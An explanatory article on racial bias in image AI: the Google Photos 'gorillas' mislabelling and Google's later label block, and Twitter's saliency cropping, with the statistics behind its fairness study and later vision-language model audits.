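# Racial bias in photo labeling and cropping: Google Photos in 2015 and Twitter from 2020

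## How photo labeling and automatic cropping work

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, found that the new Google Photos app had grouped pictures of him and a Black friend under the label "Gorillas", according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. In September 2020 users of Twitter (now X) complained that its software favored light-skinned people over dark-skinned ones when it automatically chose which part of an image to show in a preview. Three of the company's researchers later investigated the complaint in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021).

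### Image classifiers

Google Photos relied on an image classifier, a program that gives a picture one or more labels from a fixed list, each with a score. To train one, engineers collect many pictures for each label and run them through a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. They compare the output with the correct labels and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network produces usable scores for every label on the list, even for pictures it was not trained on.

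Engineers set a threshold score that a label must reach before users see it. In an invented example, a photo of a dog on a beach scores 0.94 for "dog", 0.88 for "beach" and 0.31 for "goat". With a threshold of 0.8, the product attaches "dog" and "beach" and discards "goat". A higher threshold reduces the number of wrong labels but leaves more photos with no label, and those photos don't appear in searches.

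*Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes an early version of Google's photo classifier, two years before Google Photos existed as a separate product. The team started with about 2,000 classes, based on popular Google+ Photos labels that a person could recognize by sight, and gathered 5,000 training pictures for each. For the launch, it kept only the 1,100 classes with the highest precision, which is the share of pictures given a label that really show the thing named. The training pictures came from the web, where a photo of a flower is often a careful close-up of one flower, while people's own photos are unposed and cluttered. Rosenberg found that the network still performed well on personal photos, but the post reports no results by the skin color of the people photographed. The 2015 classifier may have differed in its details.

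Google Photos launched on May 28, 2015. Sabharwal (2015) promised in *Picture this* that users would not have to tag anything, because the app grouped photos by people, places and things and let users find any of them with a simple search. One label could therefore be both an album heading and a search term. The grouping was private, so the owner of the photos was normally the first person to see a wrong label.

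### Rare errors and average accuracy

In its first year the app reached 200 million monthly users and applied 2 trillion labels, according to Sabharwal (2016) in *Google Photos*. At that scale even a very low error rate produces many errors. If one label in a billion were a grave insult to the person in the photo, a rate invented here for illustration, the 2 trillion labels would include about 2,000 such insults.

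The chance of escaping altogether is small too. If an error has probability p on each photo, and the errors are independent, then the chance of at least one error in N photos is

1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to 1 − e^(−pN).

If p were one in 100 million, an invented figure, a laboratory test on 100,000 photos would find no error 99.9% of the time, and the engineers could reasonably think the problem absent. Across a billion photos, the expected number of errors, pN, is 10, and the chance of no error falls to about 1 in 22,000. Real errors are not independent, because ten photos of the same person at the same concert look much alike, and if the classifier fails on one, it may well fail on the others. This clustering makes it somewhat more likely that there will be no errors than the formula implies, but it doesn't change the expected number.

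A low average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed between groups. For example, a classifier that makes 100 serious errors on a test set of one million photos of people is 99.99% accurate. If 900,000 of the photos show people from group A and 100,000 show people from group B, those errors could include 10 on group A and 90 on group B. The error rate would then be one in 90,000 for group A and about one in 1,100 for group B, or 81 times as high. Eliminating all 90 of group B's errors would raise the overall accuracy by less than one hundredth of a percentage point, so a team that watches only the overall figure has little reason to notice them.

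Yee and colleagues make the same point about machine learning in general, writing that designers aim for a low average error and often do not account for errors that affect some groups more than others. They cite research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that widely used commercial face-recognition products were significantly less accurate for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men.

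### Twitter's cropping model

Twitter's software cropped images for previews. Users uploaded millions of images a day, in many shapes, and the company wanted previews of a consistent size so that people could see more tweets at a glance. Its older software centered the preview on the most prominent face it could detect. But many pictures contain no face, and the detector often missed faces and sometimes detected one where there was none. When it found no face, it used the middle of the picture, which could produce awkward crops. In January 2018 Twitter announced a replacement based on saliency.

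Saliency is how likely people are to look at a given spot in a picture, as predicted by a model trained on human eye movements and similar data. Researchers collect eye-movement data with eye trackers, which record where a viewer's gaze rests. People tend to look at faces, text, animals, other objects and regions of high contrast. Twitter assumed that the spot people are most likely to look at is a good place to center a preview.

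The company built on DeepGaze II, a published gaze-prediction network, which Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, describe in a single formula:

Q(x, y | I) ∝ exp( R(U(F(I))) ∗ G_σ + log Q(x, y) )

I is the picture. F is a large network, already trained to recognize objects, that turns the picture into feature maps, which are grids showing where certain visual patterns occur. U enlarges these grids, and R, a small "readout" network, combines them into one. G_σ blurs the result. The term log Q(x, y) raises the values near the center, because viewers tend to look there whatever the picture shows. Scaling the values to sum to one gives the probability that a viewer looks at each position.

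DeepGaze II was too slow for a site that had to crop every upload immediately, because it needed about 241 billion arithmetic operations for a 640-by-480-pixel picture. Theis and colleagues at Twitter shrank it in two ways.

Twitter's researchers began with knowledge distillation, in which a small network is trained to reproduce the output of a large one. They trained ten copies of DeepGaze II and averaged the copies' saliency maps. They then trained smaller networks with a weight of 0.9 on matching those averages and 0.1 on matching human gaze data.

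They then pruned the network by removing feature maps that contribute little. For each map, they estimated ΔL, the rise in prediction error if they deleted it, and ΔC, the change in computation, which is negative because a deletion saves work. They repeatedly deleted the map with the lowest value of ΔL + β·ΔC, where β sets how much accuracy they would give up for speed. The method is called Fisher pruning because their estimate of ΔL is closely related to a statistical quantity called Fisher information.

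The two resulting designs, FastGaze and DenseGaze, needed about 11 and 13 billion operations in the versions that the team submitted to a public benchmark. DenseGaze ran roughly ten times as fast as DeepGaze II at equal accuracy on one standard measure. A version 39 times as fast produced somewhat blurrier maps but still responded to faces, people, objects, signs and text. The team scored its networks on four measures of how well predicted gaze matched recorded gaze, none of which compares how the networks treat different groups of people.

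Accounts of the training data differ slightly. Yee and colleagues list the public datasets SALICON, MIT1003 and CAT2000. Theis and colleagues trained on the first two and state that they used CAT2000 only for evaluation. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane point out in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* that the 2018 announcement mentioned only "some third-party saliency data". Twitter may have retrained the production model on all three datasets, but the published descriptions don't confirm this.

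### From saliency scores to a crop

Yee and colleagues describe how the software turned a saliency map into a crop. It divided the picture into a grid of points, and the model gave each point a saliency score. The point with the highest score became the focal point. This rule, called argmax, always selects the highest-scoring option, however small its lead.

Next the software used a coarse 10-by-10 grid to check whether the saliency map was nearly symmetric from left to right. The map passed if the 95th percentile of the differences between the two sides, after some scaling, was below a set limit. If it passed, the software made a center crop. Otherwise the software placed the crop around the focal point and trimmed only the width or the height to reach the required shape. It repeated the cropping for each shape that different devices needed.

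Twitter said in 2021 that its software centered the crop on the highest-scoring point. If that point was too close to an edge, the software had to shift the crop to keep it inside the picture.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tall picture is 600 pixels wide and 3,000 high. One face is 300 pixels from the top and another is 2,700 pixels from the top, with blank space between them. Both are well to the left of the middle, so the map fails the symmetry test. The upper face has a peak saliency of 0.80 on an arbitrary scale and the lower face has 0.81, so the focal point is on the lower face.

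The timeline uses a wide preview whose height is 0.56 times its width. The software keeps the full width of 600 pixels and cuts the height to 336, leaving the strip from 2,532 to 2,868 pixels below the top. The lower face fills the preview, and the upper face is cut out. A square preview would run from 2,400 to 3,000 pixels and also leave out the upper face. If the upper face had scored 0.82, these crops would all have shown it instead.

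No ordinary preview could show both faces, since it would have to be at least four times as high as it is wide. Some other cropping programs use the whole saliency map, for example by looking for the crop with the greatest total saliency, but they would also have to leave out one of the faces here. Argmax always picks the higher-scoring face, even when the lead is only 0.01, so everyone who uploads the picture gets the same face in the preview. If the software instead chose a face at random in proportion to the scores, the one lower in the picture would appear about 50.3% of the time. Yee and colleagues coined the term "argmax bias" for the social effect of this all-or-nothing choice.

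### Representational harm

The harm at issue is representational harm, which comes from how a group is depicted rather than from refusing anyone a job, a loan or a service. Yee and colleagues define it as harm from a depiction that reinforces the subordination of some groups along lines of identity such as race or class. They include stereotyping, denigration, under-representation and the failure to recognize someone's humanity among its types. The "gorillas" label was both denigration and a failure to recognize someone's humanity. A preview that regularly left out Black people would be under-representation.

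The way a system represents people can also lead to material harm. Yee and colleagues give the example of search advertising, where searches for names that people perceive as Black were more likely to bring up ads about arrest records. Such ads can hurt a person's chances of getting a job.

Accuracy figures reflect little of the harm a wrong label can do. Rosenberg noted in 2013 that the errors of Google's classifier often seemed reasonable, because it confused things that look similar, such as a donkey and a dog or a banana slug and a snake. In a plain count of wrong labels, a donkey labeled "dog" counts the same as a Black woman labeled "gorillas". The second error is worse because of the racist history of comparing Black people to apes, and the pixels of a photo don't contain that history.

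White people in Europe and North America justified slavery, and later dehumanized freed Black people, with 18th-century pseudo-science that linked Africans to monkeys, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts. Wulf Hund and Charles Mills argue in The Conversation that the comparison served slavery, because treating people as property on a large scale required a theory that cast them as less than human. In 1854 Josiah Nott and George Gliddon published *Types of Mankind*, the leading American text on racial differences, with illustrations comparing Black people to chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. Films, novels and comic strips spread the idea to people who didn't read scientific books, and spectators still throw bananas at Black athletes.

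Alciné recognized the reference at once, and told WNYC in *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) that the word "gorilla" had been used against Black people as far back as slavery. In the laboratory studies of *Not yet human* (2008), US citizens implicitly associated Black people with apes, which made them more willing to endorse violence against Black suspects.

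## Google Photos from 2015 to 2026: the "gorillas" label and its removal

On the evening of Sunday, June 28, 2015, Jacky Alciné noticed that Google Photos had started sorting his pictures into categories. He told WNYC that it had recognized his brother's graduation, and his screenshot, which CBS News described, also showed sensible albums of airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars. But the app had put a series of pictures with a friend under the heading "Gorillas". Alciné posted the screenshot on Twitter with an obscenity aimed at Google Photos and the words "My friend's not a gorilla."

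Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social, replied about two hours later and asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015) quotes him as tweeting, "This is 100% Not OK." A couple of hours after his first reply, he announced that Google was working on a fix. A Google spokeswoman said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and promised immediate action to keep such results from appearing. According to WNYC, Google resolved the matter within 14 hours.

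Accounts differ on who appeared in the mislabeled photos and how many there were. CBS News described selfies of Alciné with a Black female friend, which matches his tweet that the app did this only to "photos I have with her". He told WNYC three months later that the pictures showed the two of them at a concert. But Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, wrote that a friend sent Alciné a link to snapshots on the new service, and that the "gorillas" folder held more than 80 photos Alciné had taken of a Black friend at a concert in Brooklyn's Prospect Park nearly a year earlier.

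The tweets are the earliest evidence, and they support the version in which both people were in the pictures. They don't show how many photos there were, because Alciné cut the results short in the screenshot for privacy. Even 80 photos would hardly be 80 independent errors. But the number mattered to Alciné, who might have let a single wrong tag go, according to Metz.

### From a failed fix to a label block

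Google first tried to keep the label while stopping it from appearing on people. In tweets reproduced in Mic's *Google Just Misidentified 2 African-Americans in the Most Racist Way Possible*, Zunger wrote that searches were "mostly fixed" but could still return photos in which the software had failed to detect a face. This suggests that Google withheld "gorilla" from any photo in which a face detector had found a face.

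Such a rule works only when the detector finds the face. If it misses the face in one photo out of ten, an album of 80 mislabeled photos shrinks to about eight, still headed "Gorillas". If the detector also misses dark-skinned faces more often than light-skinned ones, the rule fails most often for the people it should protect. Zunger's longer-term fixes included "better recognition of dark-skinned faces" and work on "words to be careful about in photos of people".

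USA Today reported that the first fix was not effective, so Google decided not to tag any photo "gorilla". This was a label block, a rule that stops a product from showing or searching for a label, whatever the classifier predicts. A block needs no new training data or retraining, so a company can apply one overnight, but it removes every correct use of the label along with the wrong ones. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) notes the same drawback in captioning systems, which can't use a word at all once developers remove it.

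### Explanations for the error

In his tweets, Zunger attributed the error to image processing, citing obscured faces and the different contrast processing that different skin tones and lighting require. He said Google had also had a problem with people "of all races" being tagged as dogs, for similar reasons. According to Mic, the program had until recently confused white faces with dogs and seals. Zunger had access to the system, but he gave this account within days of the complaint and without figures.

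The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) gave another explanation, from two former Google employees who had worked on the technology. They said that the company had not included enough photos of Black people in the training data, so the system confused darker-skinned people with gorillas. They added that Google had missed the problem before launch because it had not asked enough employees to test the feature.

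The two explanations are compatible. A network trained on few dark-skinned faces has little chance to learn how such faces look in poor light or half hidden. The point about testing is also plausible, since USA Today reported that African Americans made up 2% of Google's workforce. If the company had picked 20 testers at random from its workforce, the chance that none of them were Black would have been about two in three.

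Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had a similar problem. It had introduced automatic tags the month before, and USA Today reported that they identified a Black man and a white woman as apes on two occasions. The white woman's case fits Zunger's remark that such confusions affected all races, but it doesn't show that they affected all races equally often, and no one published the rates.

None of the press accounts cited here mentions Google publishing a technical analysis of the failure, and it is unclear whether it ever did. The New York Times relied on former employees to explain the cause. Their explanations don't fully address a distinction that Alciné, a programmer, drew at the time: "I understand HOW this happens; the problem is moreso on the WHY." He later compared training data to the ingredients of a lasagna, telling Metz that a mistake made early ruins the whole dish.

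Some years later, Google's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a person who worked at Google at the time and spoke to The New York Times. The camera used AI to tell familiar visitors from strangers. Google rushed to fix the problem before users had access to the product. The report relies on that one unnamed source. If it is right, Google's testing had improved by then, but at least one of its systems still had the underlying weakness.

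### Outside tests in 2018 and 2023

In 2018 WIRED magazine checked on the promised fixes by running 40,000 images containing animals through Google Photos, according to New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018). The app did well on many animals, including pandas and poodles, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It did find baboons, gibbons and marmosets, as well as orangutans, according to Đuđić Kalinin's *There, I fixed it*.

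In the test, Google Photos could find capuchin and colobus monkeys as long as the search did not include the word "monkey". The classifier could evidently recognize these animals, and the app was blocking the search term. A Google spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that the company had blocked "gorilla" since the 2015 incident and was also blocking the other three terms. The spokesperson said image labeling was "nowhere near perfect".

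WIRED also searched for people by race. "African American" returned a picture of a grazing antelope, according to Đuđić Kalinin. "Black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photos of people of the right gender, whatever their skin color. Đuđić Kalinin infers from this that Google had restricted racial categories too, though the spokesperson confirmed this only for the primate terms.

The New York Times repeated the exercise in 2023 with a much smaller collection of 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats, kangaroos and most other animals, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection contained all of them. The only primates it recognized were lemurs, which are more distantly related to humans.

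The 44 images must have included very few of each species, so a single failed search could have been an ordinary miss. Five failures, all for monkeys and apes, are less likely to be chance. A Google spokesman, Michael Marconi, confirmed that the company had prevented the app from labeling anything as a monkey or ape. Searches for baboons and orangutans had worked in 2018, so Google must have widened the block after that.

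Both publications also tested other products with photos of gorillas. Firstpost's *Google has 'fixed' its algorithm that categorised people as 'Gorillas'* (2018) reports WIRED's results for Google Assistant and for Cloud Vision, an image-labeling service that Google sells to businesses.

| Product | WIRED, 2018 | The New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | No results | No results |
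| Google Lens (search by photo) | Did not identify a gorilla | Gave no label, but showed photos of other gorillas |
| Google Assistant | Identified a gorilla | – |
| Google Cloud Vision | Identified gorillas and chimpanzees | – |
| Apple Photos | – | Found only pictures containing the written word, such as one of Gorilla Tape |
| Amazon Photos | – | Returned gorillas mixed with other primates |
| Microsoft OneDrive | – | Found nothing for any animal |

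Cloud Vision is the best evidence that Google could recognize gorillas while Google Photos could not find them. MIT Technology Review's *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas* (2018) concluded from it that the removal was specific to Google Photos, and called the removal a public-relations move. Lens supports the same conclusion, because it matched the gorilla with pictures of other gorillas even though it did not name any of four kinds of primate. It did name a dog's likely breed.

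Apple declined to comment, so a block in its app can only be inferred from search results. Much like Google's, the app found most animals accurately but failed to find most primates. More than three years earlier, *Suggested searches in Apple Photos* (2019) described a search for "gorilla" that returned nothing although the user had photos of gorillas. Microsoft's OneDrive could not find a cat either, so its results don't show whether Microsoft had a block.

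### The argument over the block

Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group, joined the company after the incident and worked with the Photos team. She supported removing the label, "at least for a while". Speaking to The New York Times, she weighed how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of perpetuating a racist stereotype. Marconi gave the same reason on Google's behalf, saying that the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

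The comparison can be written as a rule. Let n be the number of gorilla photos that the label would help people find in a year, and b the benefit of each. Let m be the number of people whom the app would call gorillas, and h the harm of each such error. The block is justified if

m × h > n × b.

For most users b is tiny, because they have few pictures of gorillas and can find them by scrolling. The harm h is large, for the historical reasons that Alciné recognized at once. Mitchell called the rare mistake that gets through "the poisoned needle in a haystack". Google's *Ask Photos* reported in 2024 that the product receives more than 6 billion photos a day, and at that scale m may never reach zero.

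This reasoning makes a strong case for the block in July 2015, when m was unknown and the first fix had just failed. Whether it still held in 2023 depends on m, which should have fallen as classifiers improved. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer-vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple might by then be able to tell primates from people but kept the feature off because another mistake would damage their reputations. A company that adds damage to its own reputation to h may keep a block long after the public would be better off without it.

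Because Google Photos blocks the label, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier behind it has improved. A search for "gorilla" returns no results whether the classifier is perfect or as bad as it was in 2015. Google told The New York Times that it had improved its technology by working with experts and diversifying its image datasets, but it never gave users a way to check. It could have kept the label hidden and still published how often the classifier confused people with apes, broken down by skin tone.

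Because the problem remained unsolved, Ordóñez asked, "How can we trust this software for other scenarios?" Computer vision also steers cars and helps the police look for suspects, and in those uses a company can't simply delete a category that causes errors. Alciné was dismayed to learn how little had changed and said he would "forever have no faith in this A.I."

A block also covers only the words on its list. Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, describes pictures of dark-skinned cartoon characters that an iPhone filed under "Animal", while a lighter-skinned version of one image did not get that label. Cloud Vision labeled only the darker version "Mammal". In most further tests with cartoon characters, a dark overlay on the skin made Cloud Vision choose an animal label over a human one. These were informal trials on drawings, and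 an iPhone had also labeled a white colleague's children "Animal". Still, changing only the skin color isolates its effect better than comparing photos of different people. A Google director called the result "unacceptable". Kayser-Bril adds that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit.

Google had handled an earlier error in Cloud Vision less drastically. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch, the organization that published Kayser-Bril's article, found that the service labeled a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer "gun", and the same hand with a light overlay "tool". Google apologized and raised the level of certainty required to show "gun". The same approach could bring back "gorilla" for clear pictures of gorillas, provided that the classifier gives low scores when it mistakes people for gorillas.

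Better training data is the more thorough remedy, but collecting it can also do harm. In 2019, contractors Google had hired to scan dark-skinned faces for a face-recognition feature on Android phones reportedly targeted homeless people and students. Google executives called the incident "very disturbing", according to The New York Times. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC in 2015 that teaching a machine to avoid every such labeling mistake would take thousands or millions of examples.

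The harm done by a missing label depends on who is using the product. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) points out that a social media platform might remove tags to avoid demeaning people, while developers of an image-tagging tool for blind users might decide that missing tags are worse than wrong ones. The paper also warns that removing tags for social groups can erase those groups. Blocking "gorilla" does not erase a social group. If Google also restricted "black woman", the loss was more serious, because a Black user could no longer find pictures of her own family by searching for that term.

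### Harmful labels in newer models

Since 2021 many image systems have relied on vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. Such a model turns a picture and a phrase each into a list of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. To label a picture, it compares the picture with every candidate label and picks the closest. The user can supply any labels, so developers can't prevent a bad one by leaving it off a fixed list.

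In 2021, OpenAI's researchers tested their model CLIP on photos of faces, with ape names among the possible labels, and it assigned non-human labels to Black people's faces more often than to others. Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test at Meta, reported in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*. They measured harmful label association, which is how often a model gives a picture of a person a demeaning label. They used more than 70,000 videos of about 8,500 people, cropped to the face. The models chose from the 1,000 object labels of ImageNet, a standard test collection, plus "people" and "face". The researchers counted 20 labels as harmful: 18 kinds of ape and monkey, "pig" and "cockroach". They classed a result as harmful if at least three of a model's top five labels came from that list.

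On average, the models gave harmful results for 72.9% of people with the darkest skin tones and 21.6% of those with lighter skin, a ratio of 3.4. BLIP-2, a newer model than CLIP, had lower rates of 44.5% and 6.7% but a higher ratio of 6.6. It also beat CLIP on standard vision tests, so progress on those tests had not narrowed the relative gap. Gender differences were less consistent. One version of CLIP produced harmful results for women about twice as often as for men, while BLIP-2 did so more often for men.

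The absolute rates are high partly because of the scoring rule. Only two labels on the list clearly meant a human, so a model could rank "face" and "people" first and second, followed by three monkey labels, and its output would still count as harmful. No photo app works this way, and the 72.9% figure doesn't estimate how often one would label a person as an ape. But the same rule applied to everyone, so it doesn't by itself explain the gap between skin tones.

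Hazirbas and colleagues also weighted the results by the models' confidence. BLIP-2 was much less confident in its harmful labels than CLIP, so a confidence threshold would filter out more of them. Larger versions of CLIP were more confident in their harmful labels than smaller versions were, so a threshold would filter out fewer of them. Face masks sharply reduced the harmful results in every model. This seems at odds with Zunger's remark about obscured faces, though the 2015 system worked differently and may have failed for different reasons.

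*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to the idea that the training data is to blame. The researchers had CLIP models retrieve faces for 374 words, and "terrorist" brought up mostly Middle Eastern men. They found the same stereotypes in a large collection of captioned images used to train such models. They also found that correcting a model for gender bias can make its racial bias worse.

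Evidence on more recent models is limited. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) put questions such as "Does the person look affectionate?" to PaliGemma 2 and Qwen2.5-VL, two models that answer in words. For "affectionate", the probability of a "yes" differed across ten skin-tone groups by more than chance would explain, for every phrasing the researchers tried. But a test of character traits can't show whether a model would mistake a person for an animal. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of harmful label association in the leading models of 2025 and 2026.

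People still report individual errors. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), a photographer says that Apple's app misidentified his black-and-white portrait of his grandmother as a dog. In the portrait, she wears a headscarf and her eyes are closed. He suspects that his artistic choices, which brought out the wrinkles on her hand and face, caused the error.

### Primate searches since Ask Photos

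Google has rebuilt its photo search since the 2023 test. Ask Photos, announced in May 2024, uses Google's Gemini models to answer questions such as what the user ate on a trip to Barcelona. Early users found it slow on easy requests, so Google later added its older "classic" search to Ask Photos for simple terms like "beach" or "dogs". "Gorilla" is also a simple term, so the old block may still apply to it even if Gemini can recognize the animal.

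*Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints that Ask Photos often struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A block on primate labels could cause this, but the same users complained that Ask Photos failed to find text in images, so poor search could explain both problems. No one seems to have published a systematic test of primate searches since Ask Photos arrived, and the current state of the block is undocumented. Since March 2026, users have been able to switch between Ask Photos and the older search, so anyone with zoo photos could test both.

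## Twitter from 2020 to 2021: the users' complaints and the company's study

On September 18, 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that the video-call program Zoom was failing to detect a Black colleague's head. Twitter's preview of his screenshots showed Madland's face and left out his colleague's (Gizmodo, 2020).

The next day Tony Arcieri, a programmer, posted what he called "a horrible experiment". He made two pictures, each about 600 pixels wide and 3,000 high, with Barack Obama at one end, Senator Mitch McConnell at the other and a long blank space between them. McConnell was at the top of one and the bottom of the other, but both previews showed him. Within about two days users had retweeted the post more than 76,000 times, according to PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020).

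Arcieri and others then varied the pictures. Changing the color of a tie made no difference, and neither did adding more images of Obama and removing the blank space. Inverting the colors changed the result, and so did using a different photo of Obama with a more obvious, higher-contrast smile.

Twitter spokeswoman Liz Kelley replied that the company had tested the model before release and found no evidence of racial or gender bias, but that it clearly had more analysis to do. The company also apologized and accepted that its testing had not gone far enough, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its ‘racist’ image cropping algorithm*.

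On October 1, Twitter described the earlier test in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). For each trial, the testers put two faces into one image in random order and recorded which face had the highest saliency. They compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian faces, and men with women, running 200 trials for each pairing.

The early test's 200 pairs were too few to reliably detect a modest preference. Twitter later measured a 54 to 46 split between white and Black faces. If that was the true split, the early test had only about a one in five chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

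In the same post, Twitter called its failure to publish the test an oversight. It promised to rely less on automatic cropping and to follow a "what you see is what you get" principle, so that photos would look the same in the timeline as they did when the user composed the tweet, with exceptions such as very long or wide photos.

### Single posts and small tests

Arcieri's pictures showed that the software cropped to one portrait of McConnell rather than one portrait of Obama, wherever the portraits were placed. Repeating the test with the same portraits added little, because argmax always gives the same result for the same picture.

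A collection of such posts is also a poor sample. Suppose 1,000 users each test a different pair of faces on a model with no racial preference. About 500 will see the white face in the preview. If only those 500 post their results, because the others found nothing to complain about, every posted example will show the model choosing the white face.

Some people posted contrary results. Höppner (2020), in *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?*, reports that the German broadcaster DW tested photos of the footballers Jerome Boateng and Bastian Schweinsteiger, then of the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise. Both times the preview showed the Black man. Dantley Davis, Twitter's chief design officer, got mixed results from his own tests.

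Vinay Prabhu, a researcher on algorithmic bias, ran a more careful test that weekend. He posted 92 pictures that each paired a white face with a Black one, using portraits from the Chicago Face Database, which have standardized lighting, expression and face position. The preview showed the Black face in 52 of them, or 57%. If both faces were equally likely to be shown, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 67%, which rules out a strong preference for white faces in pictures of this kind but not a weak one.

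Prabhu had planned a larger test but began to doubt whether he should run it. According to VentureBeat's *Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*, he feared that people would treat his 40 to 52 result as proof that the software was not racist. He had also come to see unbiased saliency cropping as "a pipe dream, and an ill-posed one at that".

In January 2021 three students in Bern, Hug, Hunziker and Scheuner, repeated his experiment with computer-generated faces. In *Twitter apparently fixed their picture cropping*, they report that the crop kept the lighter face in 14 of 30 pairs and the darker face in another 14. In the remaining two the result depended on which face was on top, so position seems to have mattered little. They suggested that Twitter had removed any earlier bias, but warned that their test was small. With 28 decided pairs, the margin of error is about 19 percentage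 points, so the model could still have had a moderate preference for lighter or darker faces.

### The WikiCeleb experiment

Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra spent about four months at Twitter investigating the model, and the company published their results in May 2021. They collected 4,073 pictures of people with Wikipedia pages, a set they called WikiCeleb, and took each person's gender and ethnic group from the linked database Wikidata. They converted the ethnic groups to the broader racial categories of the US census and dropped any combination of race and gender with fewer than 100 pictures. This left four subgroups: 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men.

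The researchers tested each of the six possible pairings of subgroups 10,000 times. Each time, they drew one picture at random from each of the two subgroups and joined the pictures side by side, filling any difference in height with black. They then ran the saliency model on the joined image and recorded which picture contained the highest-scoring point. Stacking the pictures vertically, as Arcieri had, made a negligible difference to the saliency maps they checked.

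Their standard of fairness was demographic parity, which here means that each group is chosen equally often when one person from each is in the picture. The usual formula allows some tolerance. It counts a result as a disparity if

P(R = 1 | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = b) ≤ 1 − ε.

R = 1 means that the model chose the person, A is the person's group, and ε is the tolerance. Group a is the one chosen less often. If ε is 0.2, group a must be chosen more than 80% as often as the other group, a threshold similar to the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US employment law.

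The model chose white women over Black men 63.5% of the time, so the ratio of Black men to white women chosen is 36.5/63.5, or 0.57. Twitter reported the other results in May 2021 as differences from an even split, so a 4% difference in favor of white people means that the model chose them 54% of the time, a ratio of 0.85.

| Comparison (favored group first) | Split | Ratio | Disparity if ε = 0.2? | Disparity if ε = 0.1? |
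|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women and Black men | 63.5 to 36.5 | 0.57 | Yes | Yes |
| Women and men | 58 to 42 | 0.72 | Yes | Yes |
| White women and Black women | 57 to 43 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| White and Black people | 54 to 46 | 0.85 | No | Yes |
| White men and Black men | 52 to 48 | 0.92 | No | No |

Whether the model passes on race therefore depends on the tolerance, ε. At 0.2, it passes when white and Black people are compared overall but fails when only white and Black women are compared. The racial gap is larger among women, which the overall figure doesn't show. The gender gap was larger than the racial one, although most of the complaints in September 2020 were about race.

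Yee and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus one percentage point. The interval accounts for random variation in drawing 10,000 pairs from a fixed set of pictures, but not for the choice of celebrities. In each comparison that involved white women, each of their 213 pictures appeared about 47 times, so a few unusual portraits could shift the result.

If the pictures were a random sample from a larger population and each had its own fixed score, the margin of error would, by a rough calculation, be about 4.5 points for white and Black women and about 3 points for white and Black men. The 7-point gap among women would still exceed the margin, but chance could explain the 2-point gap among men. WikiCeleb also consists mainly of pictures of celebrities from the US and other Western countries, so it is not a random sample of what people post on Twitter.

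The racial labels are also a problem, because people with the same recorded ancestry can look very different. The researchers had hoped to use a dataset with skin-tone labels from the Gender Shades project but ran into licensing issues, according to the AI Incident Database. Yee later called the paper "pretty limited in scope" in an interview for Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) and said it had oversimplified race to Black and white.

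### Unjoined pictures and the contrast explanation

In one of two variants of the experiment, the researchers scaled every picture to a height of 256 pixels before joining it to another, and the results hardly changed. This answers the possible objections that larger pictures had an advantage and that the black filler had distorted the scores, since pictures of equal height need no filler.

The other variant had a bigger effect. The researchers ran the model on each picture alone and then compared the two highest scores. The model still favored women over men by a similar margin. But its preference for white women over Black women shrank, and Black men now had the higher score more often than white men.

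The racial preference depended both on the faces and on what else was in the image when the model scored it. The joined test, which placed two portraits side by side, is more relevant to Twitter because cropping can only favor one person over another when both appear in the same image. But two unrelated portraits side by side make an unusual picture, and the size of the effect could be quite different in ordinary group photos.

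Yee and colleagues suggest that the model favored high contrast. Most WikiCeleb pictures had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. Prabhu's portraits had plain white backgrounds, and the model chose the Black faces in them slightly more often, which fits this explanation. The highest-scoring point was sometimes an eye, and dark eyes contrast more with light skin. In a small preliminary test, the model also chose Asian people over white people 60% of the time, which the researchers thought might be due to darker eyes on skin of similar lightness.

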